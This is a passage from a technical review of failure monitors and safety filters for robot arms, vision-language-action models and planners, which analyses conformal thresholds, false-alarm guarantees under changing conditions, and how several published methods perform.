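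Compound drift was the exception, with false-alarm rates rising to between 19% and 37%. Jadhav and colleagues attribute this to the large number of failures, and the arithmetic of the threshold rule supports this explanation. On two of the suites, about 77% of episodes failed under compound drift, leaving only about 14 successes per block. If the drift raised the scores of successful episodes by 0.2, the threshold would need at least five false alarms to catch up, which is more than a third of those successes. A version of the monitor that used the same threshold rule but never refitted its last layer had lower rates, between 14% and 28%. Refitting on a run of failures may therefore have made the problem worse, perhaps by raising the scores of all episodes.

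SFF also flagged more failures than the version with the fixed layer. Across the five test suites, SFF raised an alarm in 79% to 97% of failing episodes, and the fixed version in 39% to 92%. These figures include late alarms. On LIBERO-10, a suite of ten long tasks, SFF raised an alarm before the time of the task's quickest success in 48% of failures, and the fixed version in 39%. Even those alarms may have come too late to prevent the failure.

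### Recorded runs on real arms

Adjusting the threshold does not help when the score no longer ranks failures above successes. Jadhav and colleagues measured ranking as the chance that a failing episode has a higher peak score than a successful episode of the same task, so a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. As in *SAFE*, they compared episodes of a task only up to the length of the shortest one. Besides the simulations, they used 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on real, low-cost SO-101 arms. They replayed each run through its VLA to recompute the activations, and switched the task or the policy version partway through each stream.

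| Test | Last layer fixed | SFF |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: LIBERO-10 | 0.707 | 0.736 |
| Simulation: LIBERO-Goal | 0.698 | 0.748 |
| Simulation: LIBERO-Plus | 0.781 | 0.802 |
| Simulation: LIBERO-Spatial, new seeds | 0.719 | 0.752 |
| Simulation: LIBERO-Spatial, retrained policy | 0.663 | 0.656 |
| Real arm: SmolVLA | 0.492 | 0.656 |
| Real arm: π0.5 | 0.552 | 0.616 |
| Real arm: π0 | 0.581 | 0.688 |
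| Real arm: MolmoAct 2 | 0.517 | 0.666 |

The gains in simulation are small, and on LIBERO-10, the main test, the 95% interval for the difference just includes zero. On LIBERO-Goal, a score that measured only how unfamiliar the activations were beat SFF, reaching 0.805. A monitor that refitted its whole network from scratch whenever it detected a drift ranked failures worse than the fixed version on every simulated suite.

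The gains were larger in the real runs but took time to appear. In the first ten runs after a switch, both versions averaged 0.53. In runs 21 to 30, SFF averaged 0.71 and the fixed version 0.51. Over all runs after the switch, SFF averaged 0.656, while a monitor that learned of the switch and refitted itself on the new task's runs averaged 0.613. Before the switch, however, SFF averaged 0.56 and the fixed version 0.62, so learning made results worse while conditions stayed the same.

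Jadhav and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for the real robot arms. Each stream had only five calibration runs, too few for a finite threshold at a 10% target, so they set the target to 50%. The evidence that success-only updating meets its target therefore comes entirely from simulation with one VLA.

### When outcomes are wrong or missing

Like the episode-level guarantee, the 21/N bound doesn't limit how many failures the monitor misses. It also applies to all successes since deployment taken together, so it can still hold despite a bad stretch like the one under compound drift. And it depends on somebody correctly labeling every outcome.

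Wrong labels bring back the ceiling on detection. Suppose 40 of 100 episodes fail and a fifth of all outcomes are mislabeled at random. The threshold moves after each of the 56 episodes labeled as successes, eight of which are really failures. A 10% target allows alarms in 5.6 of the 56, so at most 70% of the eight mislabeled failures can contain an alarm. Because the mislabeling is random and the same threshold applies to all failures, even a monitor with a perfect score could flag at most about 70% of all failures.

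Jadhav and colleagues tested wrong, missing and late outcomes in replay, but they altered only the labels used to refit the last layer, while the threshold still received the true ones. With a fifth of the labels flipped, the ranking score fell by 0.006 to 0.038 in simulation and by 0.036 on the real runs. Leaving out half the labels had little effect in simulation but lowered the score by 0.060 on the real runs, which had fewer labels to begin with. The effect of wrong, missing or late outcomes on false alarms remains untested.

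The monitor itself causes the most serious loss of labels. In all of these experiments the robot continued after an alarm, so every outcome was available. In service, an alarm stops the arm, and nobody learns whether the attempt would have succeeded. Success-only updating can then use only the successes without an alarm, and each of these lowers the threshold, so it never rises. A threshold that starts at 0.70 falls to 0.50 after 40 such successes and keeps falling until every attempt sets off an alarm. Counting each stopped attempt as a false alarm avoids this decline, but then correct and false alarms again count toward the same allowance.

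One solution is to let some attempts, chosen at random, continue after an alarm. If half of them continue, each false alarm observed this way must count as two, so it should raise the threshold by 0.09 instead of 0.045. Without this correction, the false-alarm rate would settle at about 18% instead of 10%. If attempts rarely continue, the correction makes the threshold jump sharply. If only one in twenty continued, a single observed false alarm would raise the threshold by 0.9, almost the whole range of the score.

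Qiao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging*, study the general version of this problem, in which a system chooses an action and records only that action's outcome. They show that the error rate on recorded outcomes can stay on target while the error rate for rarely chosen actions is far off. In one of their examples, the rarest action had a probability as low as 0.1%, and ACI's nominal 90% prediction sets contained only about 42% of its outcomes. They correct for this by dividing each observed error by the probability of observing it. Their proof requires that probability to be known and to stay above some positive minimum, and the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy grows in inverse proportion to that minimum. A monitor that always stops the arm at an alarm has a minimum of zero, so the proof does not apply.

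Jadhav and colleagues also tried random continuation, stopping half the alarmed episodes, and found that ranking changed by no more than 0.019. Again they altered only the labels for the last layer, so the test does not show whether the threshold would hold its target. Continuing after an alarm also lets some real failures happen. A warehouse operator might accept those failures for better calibration, but they would be hard to justify for an arm working next to a patient. There, someone would have to judge the stopped attempts another way, perhaps by continuing them in a simulator, if one is accurate enough.

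### What other online thresholds count as errors

Three other robotics methods adjust thresholds during operation and mostly avoid the labeling problem, because none of them counts false alarms. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) predicts collisions of simulated cars. *AdaptNC* (Tumu, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) predicts regions that should contain future positions. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) presents ConformalDAgger, which a robot uses to decide when to ask a human expert for help.

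| Method | What counts as an error | When the error becomes known |
|---|---|---|
| Jadhav and colleagues | An alarm in a successful episode | At the end of the episode, if it runs to the end |
| Lin and colleagues | A predicted safety margin that is too optimistic by more than the threshold | Five steps later |
| Tumu and colleagues | A true outcome outside the predicted region | Once the predicted steps have passed |
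| Zhao and colleagues | An expert action outside the interval around the robot's action | Only when the expert acts |

Lin and colleagues' monitor predicts how close a car will come to an obstacle over the next five steps and raises an alarm when the predicted margin is smaller than the current threshold. Five steps later, the car's actual path gives the true margin, so each prediction can be checked whether or not there was an alarm. But the 10% target applies to overly optimistic predictions, not to alarms. For a small race car under its training conditions, the monitor with ACI caught 90% of violations, compared with 40% for the bare prediction, but the share of alarms that were correct fell from 93% to 56% even though the method was working as designed.

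With five of the car's 21 distance-sensor rays missing, ACI alone caught only 56% of violations. Adding predictors retrained on recent mistakes raised this to 94%, though the share of alarms that were correct fell from 92% to 76%. Lin and colleagues' safety theorem covers only periods in which the monitor raises no alarm. If the car braked at an alarm, the true margin would reflect the braking, and one could no longer tell whether the original prediction was right.

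Each of Tumu and colleagues' tests is a single run of 6,000 steps, without alarms or episodes, in which the robot observes the true outcome whatever it does with the prediction. Their method changes the shape of the predicted region as well as its size. With a 90% target, it covered 90.6% to 92.5% of outcomes in three simulated settings, while DtACI, which changes only the size, covered 80.0% to 92.2%. After each change of shape, the method recomputes its threshold by replaying recent data, and its long-run guarantee for a single step size holds only if the effect of these corrections averages out to zero over time. SFF needs no such condition because it keeps the same threshold when the score changes and corrects it after later successes.

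ConformalDAgger comes closest to the problem of hidden outcomes. The robot can check its interval only when the expert acts, so the method updates the interval only when it sees the expert's action, and divides each update by the probability of seeing it. Zhao and colleagues state a long-run bound that requires no conditions on the data. The bound can hold only on average over the random timing of the expert's actions, because the interval would stay unchanged if the expert happened not to act during a long run of errors.

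In ConformalDAgger, errors widen the interval, and a wide interval makes the robot ask for help, which produces more labels. When the simulated expert switched to a new goal, it went from intervening about 20% of the time to about 60%. A monitor that stops the robot reduces feedback instead, because stopping removes the label that would show whether the alarm was right.

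## What is left of each guarantee when conditions change?

Suppose the door-closing arm moves to a building with heavier doors. It still closes them, but the strain raises its failure score, and successful attempts now peak between 0.70 and 0.95. With its threshold of 0.64, set from 19 attempts on lighter doors, the monitor would stop all of these attempts. The new episodes are not exchangeable with the calibration set, so the 5% guarantee no longer applies and the false-alarm rate can be anything up to 100%.

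### No threshold is safe against every change

Raising the threshold does not solve the problem if conditions can change in any way at all. However high a finite threshold is, the next successful episode's scores may all lie above it, and the chance of a false alarm is then 100%. A time-varying threshold fails in the same way, because the scores can exceed it at every step.

Choosing the threshold at random does not help either. To keep the chance of a false alarm at or below α under every possible change, the threshold must have at most an α chance of lying below any given score, however large. It can therefore be finite with probability at most α, and when it is infinite the monitor never raises an alarm. With α = 5%, the monitor would be off in at least 95% of episodes and would catch at most 5% of failures, no more than it would by raising alarms at random in 5% of episodes.

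The argument assumes that any score could belong to a successful episode, but some observations rule out success. If the task is to carry a glass to a table and the glass lies in pieces on the floor, the attempt has failed under any conditions. A monitor that reacts only to such evidence never raises a false alarm, but its alarms come too late to prevent the failure. To predict a failure, a monitor has to react to signs that could also appear in a successful episode.

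Not every change is harmful. If successful episodes peak no higher than before, the 5% bound still holds.

### How a long-run average absorbs a bad stretch

A guarantee on the long-run average can hold under any change because it does not limit the chance of a false alarm in the next episode. With a 10% target, the rule that moves the threshold only after successes raises it by 0.045 after a false alarm and lowers it by 0.005 otherwise. If the threshold starts at 0.64 and every success on the heavier doors peaks at 0.90, the first six successes all contain false alarms, which raise the threshold to 0.91. After that, about one success in ten contains a false alarm.

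The six early alarms are about five more than the target allows. While the heavy doors remain, the rule never offsets these extra alarms with fewer later ones, but they add less to the average as the record grows. The false-alarm rate since the move is about 20% after 54 successes and 11% after 540. The bound of 21/N holds throughout, but after only six successes it is too loose to rule out any rate.

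If the arm returns to the lighter doors, the rule compensates. Successes there peak at 0.64 or lower, so the threshold falls from 0.91 to 0.64 over 54 successes without a false alarm, which cancels the earlier excess exactly. But the monitor misses some failures while the threshold is high. Failing attempts that peak at 0.80 would have triggered an alarm before the move, but now go unnoticed until the arm has completed more than 20 successes.

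### Fixed thresholds in unfamiliar settings

Xu and colleagues saw something close to the heavy-door example on two real robot arms. In one test, the arms had to fold a red towel that started out crumpled instead of flat, with a blue spatula beside it. In another, they had to wipe up a spill with a green towel, although the training data contained only white and gray ones. The arms succeeded in 29 of 50 episodes with the crumpled towel and 20 of 50 with the green one. Most scores performed worse with bands calibrated under normal conditions than with bands calibrated in the new setting. In some cases, the monitor using the normal-condition bands flagged every episode, including the successes.

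Bands calibrated on successes from the new setting avoided much of this, but the evidence is limited. The 20 test episodes for each task contained 12 successes with the crumpled towel and 6 with the green towel, so each false alarm in the green-towel test changed the measured rate by 17 percentage points. Calibration used 17 of the crumpled-towel successes and 14 of the green-towel ones, which was too few for a 5% bound. After the split, 13 and 10 of these were left to set the band's height, and the lowest bounds a finite threshold can guarantee with those numbers are 7% and 9%.

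Xu and colleagues think this happened because even successful episodes were often slow or jittery in the new settings. The scores themselves may also be a cause, since several of them measure how unfamiliar the camera images are, and a green towel is unfamiliar whether or not the arms succeed. Scores from the first few steps, before the arms have done much, would help distinguish the two explanations.

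In simulation, Xu and colleagues raised a camera by 10 cm partway through each episode. The policy's success rate on the nut-and-peg task fell from 90% to 63%, yet they judge that the bands set under normal conditions still worked well. For one score, with α near 5%, weighted accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.46 on that task, fell slightly on another and rose on two. Weighted accuracy combines false alarms and missed failures, so these figures do not show how the false-alarm rate changed.

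Tests on unseen tasks often have the same limitation. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* calibrates bands on some tasks and tests them on others, using two groups of tasks on a real arm. In the group with cubes, the *SAFE* monitor's balanced accuracy fell from 99.2% on seen tasks to 79.7% on unseen ones, while the paper's own monitor fell from 96.6% to 91.4%. In the kitchen group, the *SAFE* monitor did better on unseen tasks, at 87.8% compared with 78.4%. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on failed and successful episodes, so 79.7% is compatible with any false-alarm rate from 0% to 41%.

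*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* describes a monitor that makes small random changes to a VLA's weights and measures how much the predicted actions vary. It uses a constant threshold because changed conditions can alter the robot's speed. The threshold was set from 50 successes under normal conditions, with α = 5%, and stayed the same in 12 simulated test suites with changed object positions, surroundings or object appearance. Balanced accuracy averaged 76% and ranged from 61% to 91%.

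The same monitor was also used on a real arm putting a cup in a box. It was calibrated on 20 successes with a green cup, then tested on 30 successes and 20 failures with a black one. Balanced accuracy was 82.5%, which is possible only if the monitor raised false alarms in 0, 3, 6 or 9 of the 30 successes. The false-alarm rate could therefore have been 0%, 10%, 20% or 30%.

A ranking score is even weaker evidence about the threshold. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) calibrates a band on three simulated tasks and tests its monitor on seven others. For one VLA, the chance that a failing episode ranks above a successful one was 86% on the seen tasks and 82% on the unseen ones. But if heavier doors raised every score by the same amount, this ranking would not change, even if every success now triggered an alarm. Jadhav and colleagues provide more direct evidence from simulated drifts, in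 which a fixed band with a 10% target had false-alarm rates of up to 23%.

### Calibrating on deliberate disturbances

If developers can guess how conditions will change, they can record such episodes in advance. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added distracting objects to scenes and reworded instructions, then ran the VLA again. On a real arm, they also used cluttered backgrounds and new objects. They added the resulting episodes to the *SAFE* monitor's training data, its calibration set, or both. The test episodes had stronger changes, including new tasks, different lighting and altered starting positions.

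The table shows F1 scores averaged over levels of α from 10% to 90%. An F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. The first column of scores is for a monitor that flags every episode.

| VLA and setting | Flag everything | *SAFE* | Disturbed calibration | Disturbed training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
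| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Using disturbed episodes for both training and calibration improved on *SAFE* in all four settings. Most of the gain came from training, which changes the score, rather than from calibration, which changes only the threshold. With π0 on the real arm, however, even the best version did worse than flagging everything.

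At α = 5%, disturbed calibration alone slightly lowered F1 in all four settings. If disturbed successes have higher scores, they raise the threshold and the monitor misses more failures, which would explain the drop. A higher threshold should also mean fewer false alarms, but F1 does not measure the false-alarm rate among successes. When Rajaprakash and colleagues pooled all their kinds of disturbance, including changes of lighting and table texture, the monitor generally did worse than with distracting objects and rewordings alone.

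They say that their method does not restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary change. It can support a weaker bound, but only for changes that the calibration set includes. Suppose one kind of disturbance accounts for a share w of the successes in the calibration mixture. If the false-alarm rate over the whole mixture is at most α, the rate for that kind is at most α/w, because its false alarms cannot exceed the total. For π0 on the real arm, 9 of the 23 calibration successes were disturbed. With that mixture and a valid 5% bound, the rate for disturbed episodes could be at most 13%.

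### Partial knowledge of the change

The bound α/w allows for the worst mix of conditions. A deployer who knows the new mix can do better by reweighting the calibration episodes. Suppose 80 of 100 calibration successes were on light doors and 20 on heavy ones, and that heavy-door successes always peak higher than light-door ones. In the new building, half of all successes are on heavy doors. With α = 5%, the ordinary threshold is the fifth-highest calibration peak. A new heavy-door success exceeds it with probability 5/21, or about 24%, and a light-door success never does, so the overall false-alarm rate is about 12%.

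The correction is to weight each calibration episode by the new share of its kind of door divided by the old share. That is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for a light door and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for a heavy one. The threshold is then set by adding up weights instead of counting episodes, so that the new episode and the calibration episodes above the threshold together have at most 5% of the total weight.

For a new heavy-door episode, the total is 50 + 50 + 2.5 = 102.5, and 5% of that is 5.1. The new episode accounts for 2.5 of the 5.1, so only one heavy-door episode can be above the threshold. The threshold is therefore the second-highest peak. A new heavy-door success exceeds it with probability 2/21, or 9.5%, and the rate over all successes is 4.8%.

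In the original rank argument, each of the 101 episodes was equally likely to be the new one. After the change, each episode's chance is proportional to its weight. The deployer must know the new mix, and the calibration set must include every kind of door. The scores for each kind of door must also follow the same distribution as before. These conditions are easier to check for a short list of door types than for everything a camera might see.

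Someone who cannot describe the change may still be able to limit its size. The total variation distance d between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. "The highest score exceeds the threshold" is such an event, so if successful episodes before and after the change are at most d apart,

P(any alarm in a new successful episode) ≤ α + d.

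With α = 0.05 and d = 0.10, the chance of a false alarm is at most 15%. A stricter calibration cannot lower this bound to 5%, because α would have to be −5%. If d were 0.04, calibrating at 1% would give a 5% bound, but that takes at least 99 successes instead of the 19 needed at 5%.

Knowing d is hard. It can't be determined from old data, and measuring a false-alarm rate near 15% to within five percentage points takes about 200 new successes. Anyone with that many could recalibrate instead, which takes only 19. The bound is therefore most useful when other knowledge can be used to limit d. For example, if at most one success in ten in the new building involves an unusual door, and the rest are like the calibration episodes, then d is at most 0.10, however unusual those doors are.

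If the change raises the peak score of any successful episode by at most 0.10, raising the threshold from 0.64 to 0.74 also preserves the 5% bound. The monitor then misses more failures.

### When the deployer causes the change

Sometimes the deployer causes the change, for example by updating the policy. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) adds an extra margin to allow for such changes. Its method is for planning rather than failure monitoring, but it also calibrates one number per run. In the main example, a car drives near a pedestrian who moves away as it approaches. The planner predicts the pedestrian's path and keeps the car outside a safety radius around it. A run's score is the largest distance between the pedestrian's predicted and actual positions at any step.

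A smaller radius lets the car pass closer, which makes the pedestrian deviate more from the prediction. Runs recorded under the old plan are therefore not exchangeable with runs under the new one. For each update, the method runs the current plan many times, takes a conformal quantile q of the scores, and sets

new radius = q + β × (largest change in the car's controls).

Here β limits how far the pedestrian's path can move per unit of change in the controls. The new controls depend on the new radius, so the method searches for the smallest radius that satisfies the equation. If the controls change at most in proportion to the radius and q is below the current radius r, the new radius can be computed directly as (q + κr)/(1 + κ), where κ combines both sensitivities. In a second test, with quadcopters, r was 8 m, q was about 1.31 m and κ was 0.6, which gave a new radius of 3.82 m.

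The resulting theorem gives a per-episode guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ over the recorded runs, the chance of a violation in a run under the new plan is at most α. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues chose α = 10% and δ = 5%. To get 95% confidence from 1,000 runs per update, they computed the quantile at 6.1% instead of 10%.

In the car test, the radius shrank from a large starting value to about 0.78, and roughly 90% or more of the pedestrian's paths stayed inside it, as intended. When a version recalibrated after every update but left out the extra margin, almost none of the paths stayed inside the radius in the early updates. This happened because the calibration data, though fresh, always came from the previous plan.

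The quadcopter test is weaker evidence. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues computed a separate quantile for each of the five other vehicles, used the largest, and stated that safety then holds for all five at once. This resembles the shortcut of setting a separate quantile at each step. If each of five independent vehicles had a 10% chance of leaving its region, the chance that at least one did would be 41%. Measured coverage stayed above 90%, but no method in the test had a collision, even without the margin, and the other vehicles had themselves learned to avoid collisions.

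To use this method, a deployer must know a safe radius for the first plan and a limit on how strongly the surroundings react to the robot. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues allow an estimate of β from data, but the theorem needs a true upper limit. The limit can also become very loose over long episodes. If each step could enlarge a difference by 5%, the difference could grow about 11-fold over the 50 steps of the car test and more than two-million-fold over the door-closing arm's 300. Physical contact is also a problem because a tiny change in grip can decide whether the gripper holds the handle or slips off. The margin covers only the effects of the planner's own updates, not other changes such as a new group of pedestrians.

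The confidence level applies to each update separately. With δ = 5%, the chance that at least one bound is invalid could reach 100% over 20 updates. Using a smaller δ for each update fixes this but requires more runs or a larger radius.

### Alarms also change the data

A monitor can cause a shift even if the doors and the policy stay the same. Suppose a company recalibrates every month using the attempts the arm completed. These exclude every attempt the monitor stopped, including those that would have succeeded. With α = 5% and large calibration sets, the first threshold stops 5% of would-be successes. The second is set using the remaining 95% and stops the top 5% of those too, for a total of 9.75%. After ten recalibrations, the false-alarm rate is 43%.

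People's responses to an alarm can also change the conditions. If an operator tidies the scene after each stop, the next attempt starts from a different state than those in the calibration set. If the company retrains the VLA on the operator's corrections, the robot's behavior changes, and so does the failure score if the monitor uses the VLA's activations.

Letting randomly chosen attempts continue also helps here, but it is slow. If the company chooses one in twenty attempts in advance to run to the end regardless of score, and calibrates only on those, it needs about 380 attempts to collect 19 successes, even if the arm never fails.

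## What do adaptive methods prove about robots that must avoid harm?

A failure monitor only raises an alarm, and a person or a fixed rule determines the response. Planners and safety filters choose the robot's response themselves. A planner picks a path, while a safety filter checks each action the policy proposes and substitutes a safer one if the action looks too risky. When roboticists use ACI in such systems, an error is usually a step on which the robot underestimated a danger, rather than a false alarm. Each theorem limits only how often the error it defines occurs, which does not necessarily limit harm.

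### Early planners

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for planning a drone's path around moving objects. The method predicts where each object will be, uses ACI to set a radius around each prediction, and keeps the drone outside that radius. An error is a step on which an object ends up outside the radius around its one-step prediction.

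They set out to keep the probability of a safe distance at or above 1 − δ at every step. Their theorem bounds only the average of these probabilities over T steps:

average probability of a safe distance ≥ 1 − δ − (δ₀ + γ)/(γT),

where δ₀ is the starting level and γ the step size. Suppose a frisbee flies toward the drone for three seconds, which is 60 steps at the planner's 20 updates per second. If δ, δ₀ and γ are all 0.05, the theorem allows an average of five steps on which the frisbee is too close, although one could be enough for a crash.

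The theorem also assumes that the planner finds an allowed path at every step. With δ = 2.5%, it did so in 84% of 1,000 simulated throws, and the drone avoided the frisbee in 99.2% of those. With δ = 5%, it did so in 81% of another 1,000, and the drone avoided the frisbee in all of those. Dixit and colleagues attribute the lack of a path to sudden changes in the radius when the step size is too large. ACI maintains its average error rate by widening the radius after an error, but this can leave the planner without an allowed path.

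In *Conformal Decision Theory* (2023), Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues adjusted the robot's caution directly, without a prediction set. A number λ controls how boldly the robot acts, and after each step

new λ = old λ + η(ε − loss),

where η is the step size, ε the target and the loss lies between 0 and 1. The theorem requires the robot to be "eventually safe": there must be a cautious setting λ_safe such that, if λ stays at or below it for K steps, the average loss over those steps is at most ε. If λ starts no more than η below λ_safe, the average loss over t ≥ K steps is at most

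ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K)/t.

The K steps allow for a robot that cannot change course immediately. A prediction set always has a safe setting, because a set that contains everything is never wrong, but a robot may have no safe setting, for example if it is already moving too fast to stop.

Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method on a recorded scene of pedestrians, with a target average distance of at least 2 m to the nearest person. The table gives some of the results.

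| Planner | Average distance | Closest approach | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 4.06 m | 0.16 m | Yes |
| Avoids ACI's prediction sets, step size 0.1 | 4.77 m | 0.79 m | Yes |
| Adjusts λ, step size 50 | 3.30 m | 0.61 m | Yes |
| Adjusts λ, step size 100 | 3.79 m | 1.14 m | No |
| Adjusts λ, step size 1,000 | 3.60 m | 1.27 m | No |

Every planner in the table met the 2 m average-distance target, even the one that ignored people, because the robot was far from people for most of the scene. Larger step sizes prevented collisions in this one scene by making the robot react faster, but a planner could meet the target without avoiding collisions.

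*Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses the eventually-safe assumption for a simulated car that switches between a fast policy and a cautious one. The car forecasts its distance to the nearest vehicle and adds a margin for forecast error. The theorem limits the long-run share of forecasts that are wrong by more than the margin. The assumption here is that forecasts become reliable enough if the margin stays large for K steps, for instance because the car slows down.

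The paper acknowledges that methods of this kind "lose the guarantee at every time-step". It also proves a bound for any stretch of W steps. If the step size is one tenth of the score's range, similar to the one in the experiments, the share of errors in the stretch is at most α + 11/W. When α is 10%, this bound exceeds 100% for stretches of 12 steps or fewer, so it allows an error at every step.

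Each simulated drive ended after 40 seconds or at the first collision. When the car could drive at up to 50 m/s, well above the 30 m/s used in training, drives lasted 13.3 seconds on average with the fast policy and 34.9 seconds with switching. Switching helped, but it also cut the average speed from 36 to 25 m/s. Some drives with switching still ended in a collision, since their average length was below 40 seconds.

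### ACoFi checks a network against itself

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) adds ACI to a learned safety filter to form a method called ACoFi. In such a filter, a neural network gives each state a safety value, which estimates how far the robot would stay from failure if a learned safe policy took over. A negative value predicts failure even under that policy. The network also estimates this value for each possible next action.

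An ordinary filter lets the task policy act if the estimate for its action is above a fixed threshold. ACoFi first subtracts a margin q. After the step, the network evaluates the state the robot has reached. If the earlier estimate was too high by more than q, the step counts as an error and ACI tends to widen the margin. Apart from a correction for discounting future steps, the theorem guarantees that

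value of the next state ≥ estimate for the action − q

on at least a share 1 − α of steps, less a term that shrinks like 1/T. If the estimate is 3.0 and q is 0.8, the computed bound is 2.2. A next state with a value of 2.0 is then an error, although the network still considers that state safe.

The robot can also hit an obstacle without the method recording a single error, because both sides of the inequality come from the same network, which may wrongly rate the area around the obstacle as safe. Huriot and colleagues assume that observed errors in the safety value go along with real changes in safety, and they describe the result as "a soft safety guarantee rather than a hard safety guarantee".

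According to a corollary, the task policy's actions lead to a value below the user's threshold on at most a share α of all steps in the long run. The paper adds that at least 1 − α of the steps under the task policy are safe in this sense, but that does not follow if the safe policy is sometimes in control. In one test with α = 20%, the task policy controlled about 576 of 1,000 steps. If all 200 permitted errors fell among those, about 35% of the task policy's steps would be unsafe.

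Huriot and colleagues also say the filter approaches the guaranteed safety margin over the whole deployment (the "aggregate deployment horizon"), not only within one task. They see this as an advantage because early tasks can calibrate the filter for later ones that have the same source of uncertainty.

But an early period with few errors builds up an allowance for later errors, as in standard ACI, and in ACoFi this allowance has no upper limit. When the level passes 1, ACoFi sets q to zero instead of forcing an error, so the level can keep rising. Suppose α and the starting level are 0.2, the step size is 0.05, and the first 1,000 steps contain no errors. The level rises to 10.2. If conditions then change so that every step is an error, q stays at zero for about 230 steps. The long-run average guarantee still holds, but the filter has no extra margin during those steps.

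In tests, ACoFi did much better than its theorem requires. The table shows the average number of unsafe steps per run, meaning steps on which the network's own safety value was too low. Runs lasted about 600 steps for the simple simulated car and 1,000 for CarGoal, a harder simulated driving task. All ACoFi results are for α = 20%.

| Test | No filter | Fixed threshold | ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|
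| Simple car, training conditions | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Simple car, random speed changes | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Simple car, random steering changes | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Simple car, both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| CarGoal | 287.2 | 140.1 | 36.0 |

An error rate of 20% would have allowed about 120 unsafe steps in each run of the simple car. In CarGoal, ACoFi used the safe policy about as often as the fixed threshold did, so its advantage seems to come from better timing. The car there reached 5.9 goals per run without a filter and about 1.2 with either one. The results do not include a count of actual collisions, so a mistake that the network failed to detect would not appear in the table.

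### A bound on world-model errors

*When World Models Lie*, by Cao and Bansal, demonstrates this weakness in a simulation. A car drives onto a slippery patch, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. The safety network's outputs remain consistent with each other, so ACoFi's error score stays at zero for several steps and the car hits an obstacle. UNISafe, a filter that measures disagreement among several learned predictors, also fails because the predictors all make the same wrong forecast.

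Cao and Bansal instead compare predictions with observations. Their filter uses a world model, a network that predicts the robot's next state in a compressed numerical form. When the next camera image arrives, another network infers the actual state in the same form. The prediction error is the distance between the predicted and inferred states. ACI turns past errors into a radius. The filter searches for the least safe state within that radius of the next prediction, and hands control to a safe policy if that state's safety value is too low. On the slippery patch, the prediction error rises, the radius grows and the car steers away in time.

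The whole-trajectory calibration in their theorem sets an upper limit on the radius, which keeps the filter from searching physically meaningless states. For each recorded trajectory, they find the error that is exceeded on only a fraction α_traj of steps. They then choose a limit that is at least as large as this error for a fraction 1 − α_cal of the trajectories. If a new trajectory is exchangeable with these, the probability that its error exceeds the limit on more than a fraction α_traj of steps is at most α_cal.

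ACI separately ensures that at most a share α + r_T of steps exceed its own radius, where r_T is the c/T margin in ACI's usual bound. The filter uses the smaller of ACI's radius and the limit, so an error outside the radius in use must exceed at least one of them. Adding the two shares gives

P(share of steps outside the radius ≤ α + α_traj + r_T) ≥ 1 − α_cal.

For their experiments on a real arm, Cao and Bansal chose α = 0.2, α_traj = α_cal = 0.25 and a step size of 0.05. The arm runs at 15 steps per second, so a 20-second attempt would have 300 steps. r_T would then be about 0.057, and the bound would be 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.057 = 0.507. So with probability at least 75%, the prediction error exceeds the radius on at most about 51% of steps, or 152 of 300. The bound can't fall below 45%, however long the attempt. The theorem gives no limit for the other trajectories, which could be up to a quarter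 of the total.

The same prediction errors could have supported a stronger guarantee. If calibration used each trajectory's largest error and the filter always searched up to the limit, the chance that any error in a trajectory fell outside the radius would be at most 25%, under the same exchangeability assumption. However, the filter would interrupt the task more often. Letting ACI shrink the radius reduces these interruptions, but the guarantee then bounds only the share of steps with errors outside the radius.

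In a simulated task, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Cao and Bansal compared their filter with ACoFi, UNISafe and LatentSafe, a filter that doesn't adapt. Under normal conditions, their filter had the fewest failures and a similar success rate to the others. When they changed the world model's time step or delayed its images, their filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than ACoFi and LatentSafe. UNISafe failed least often under these changes, but it left many attempts unfinished.

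The hardware task was to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can. The arm replayed 20 recorded successes and 20 recorded failures in each of three conditions: normal, a sudden forceful throw, and images delayed by ten steps. With four filters, this made 480 runs. Under normal conditions, all four filters prevented many failures. In forceful throws, the new filter and UNISafe still prevented many, but ACoFi and LatentSafe prevented few. With delayed images, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the other three.

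These results support using observed prediction errors as a warning signal, but the recorded actions in the replays did not respond to the filter's interventions, as a policy in service would. Cao and Bansal state that their method is reactive and "does not provide formal safety guarantees". They also warn that a filter's recovery actions can make new trajectories differ from the calibration set, which would violate the theorem's assumption.

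### From a wrong prediction to a collision

A prediction error does not always cause harm. If a pedestrian on the far side of a square turns unexpectedly, the prediction is wrong but the robot is in no danger. This is one reason real failure rates can be far below the permitted error rate. But a limit on the average error rate does not prevent errors from clustering at the worst moments, such as when people change direction because the robot is close.

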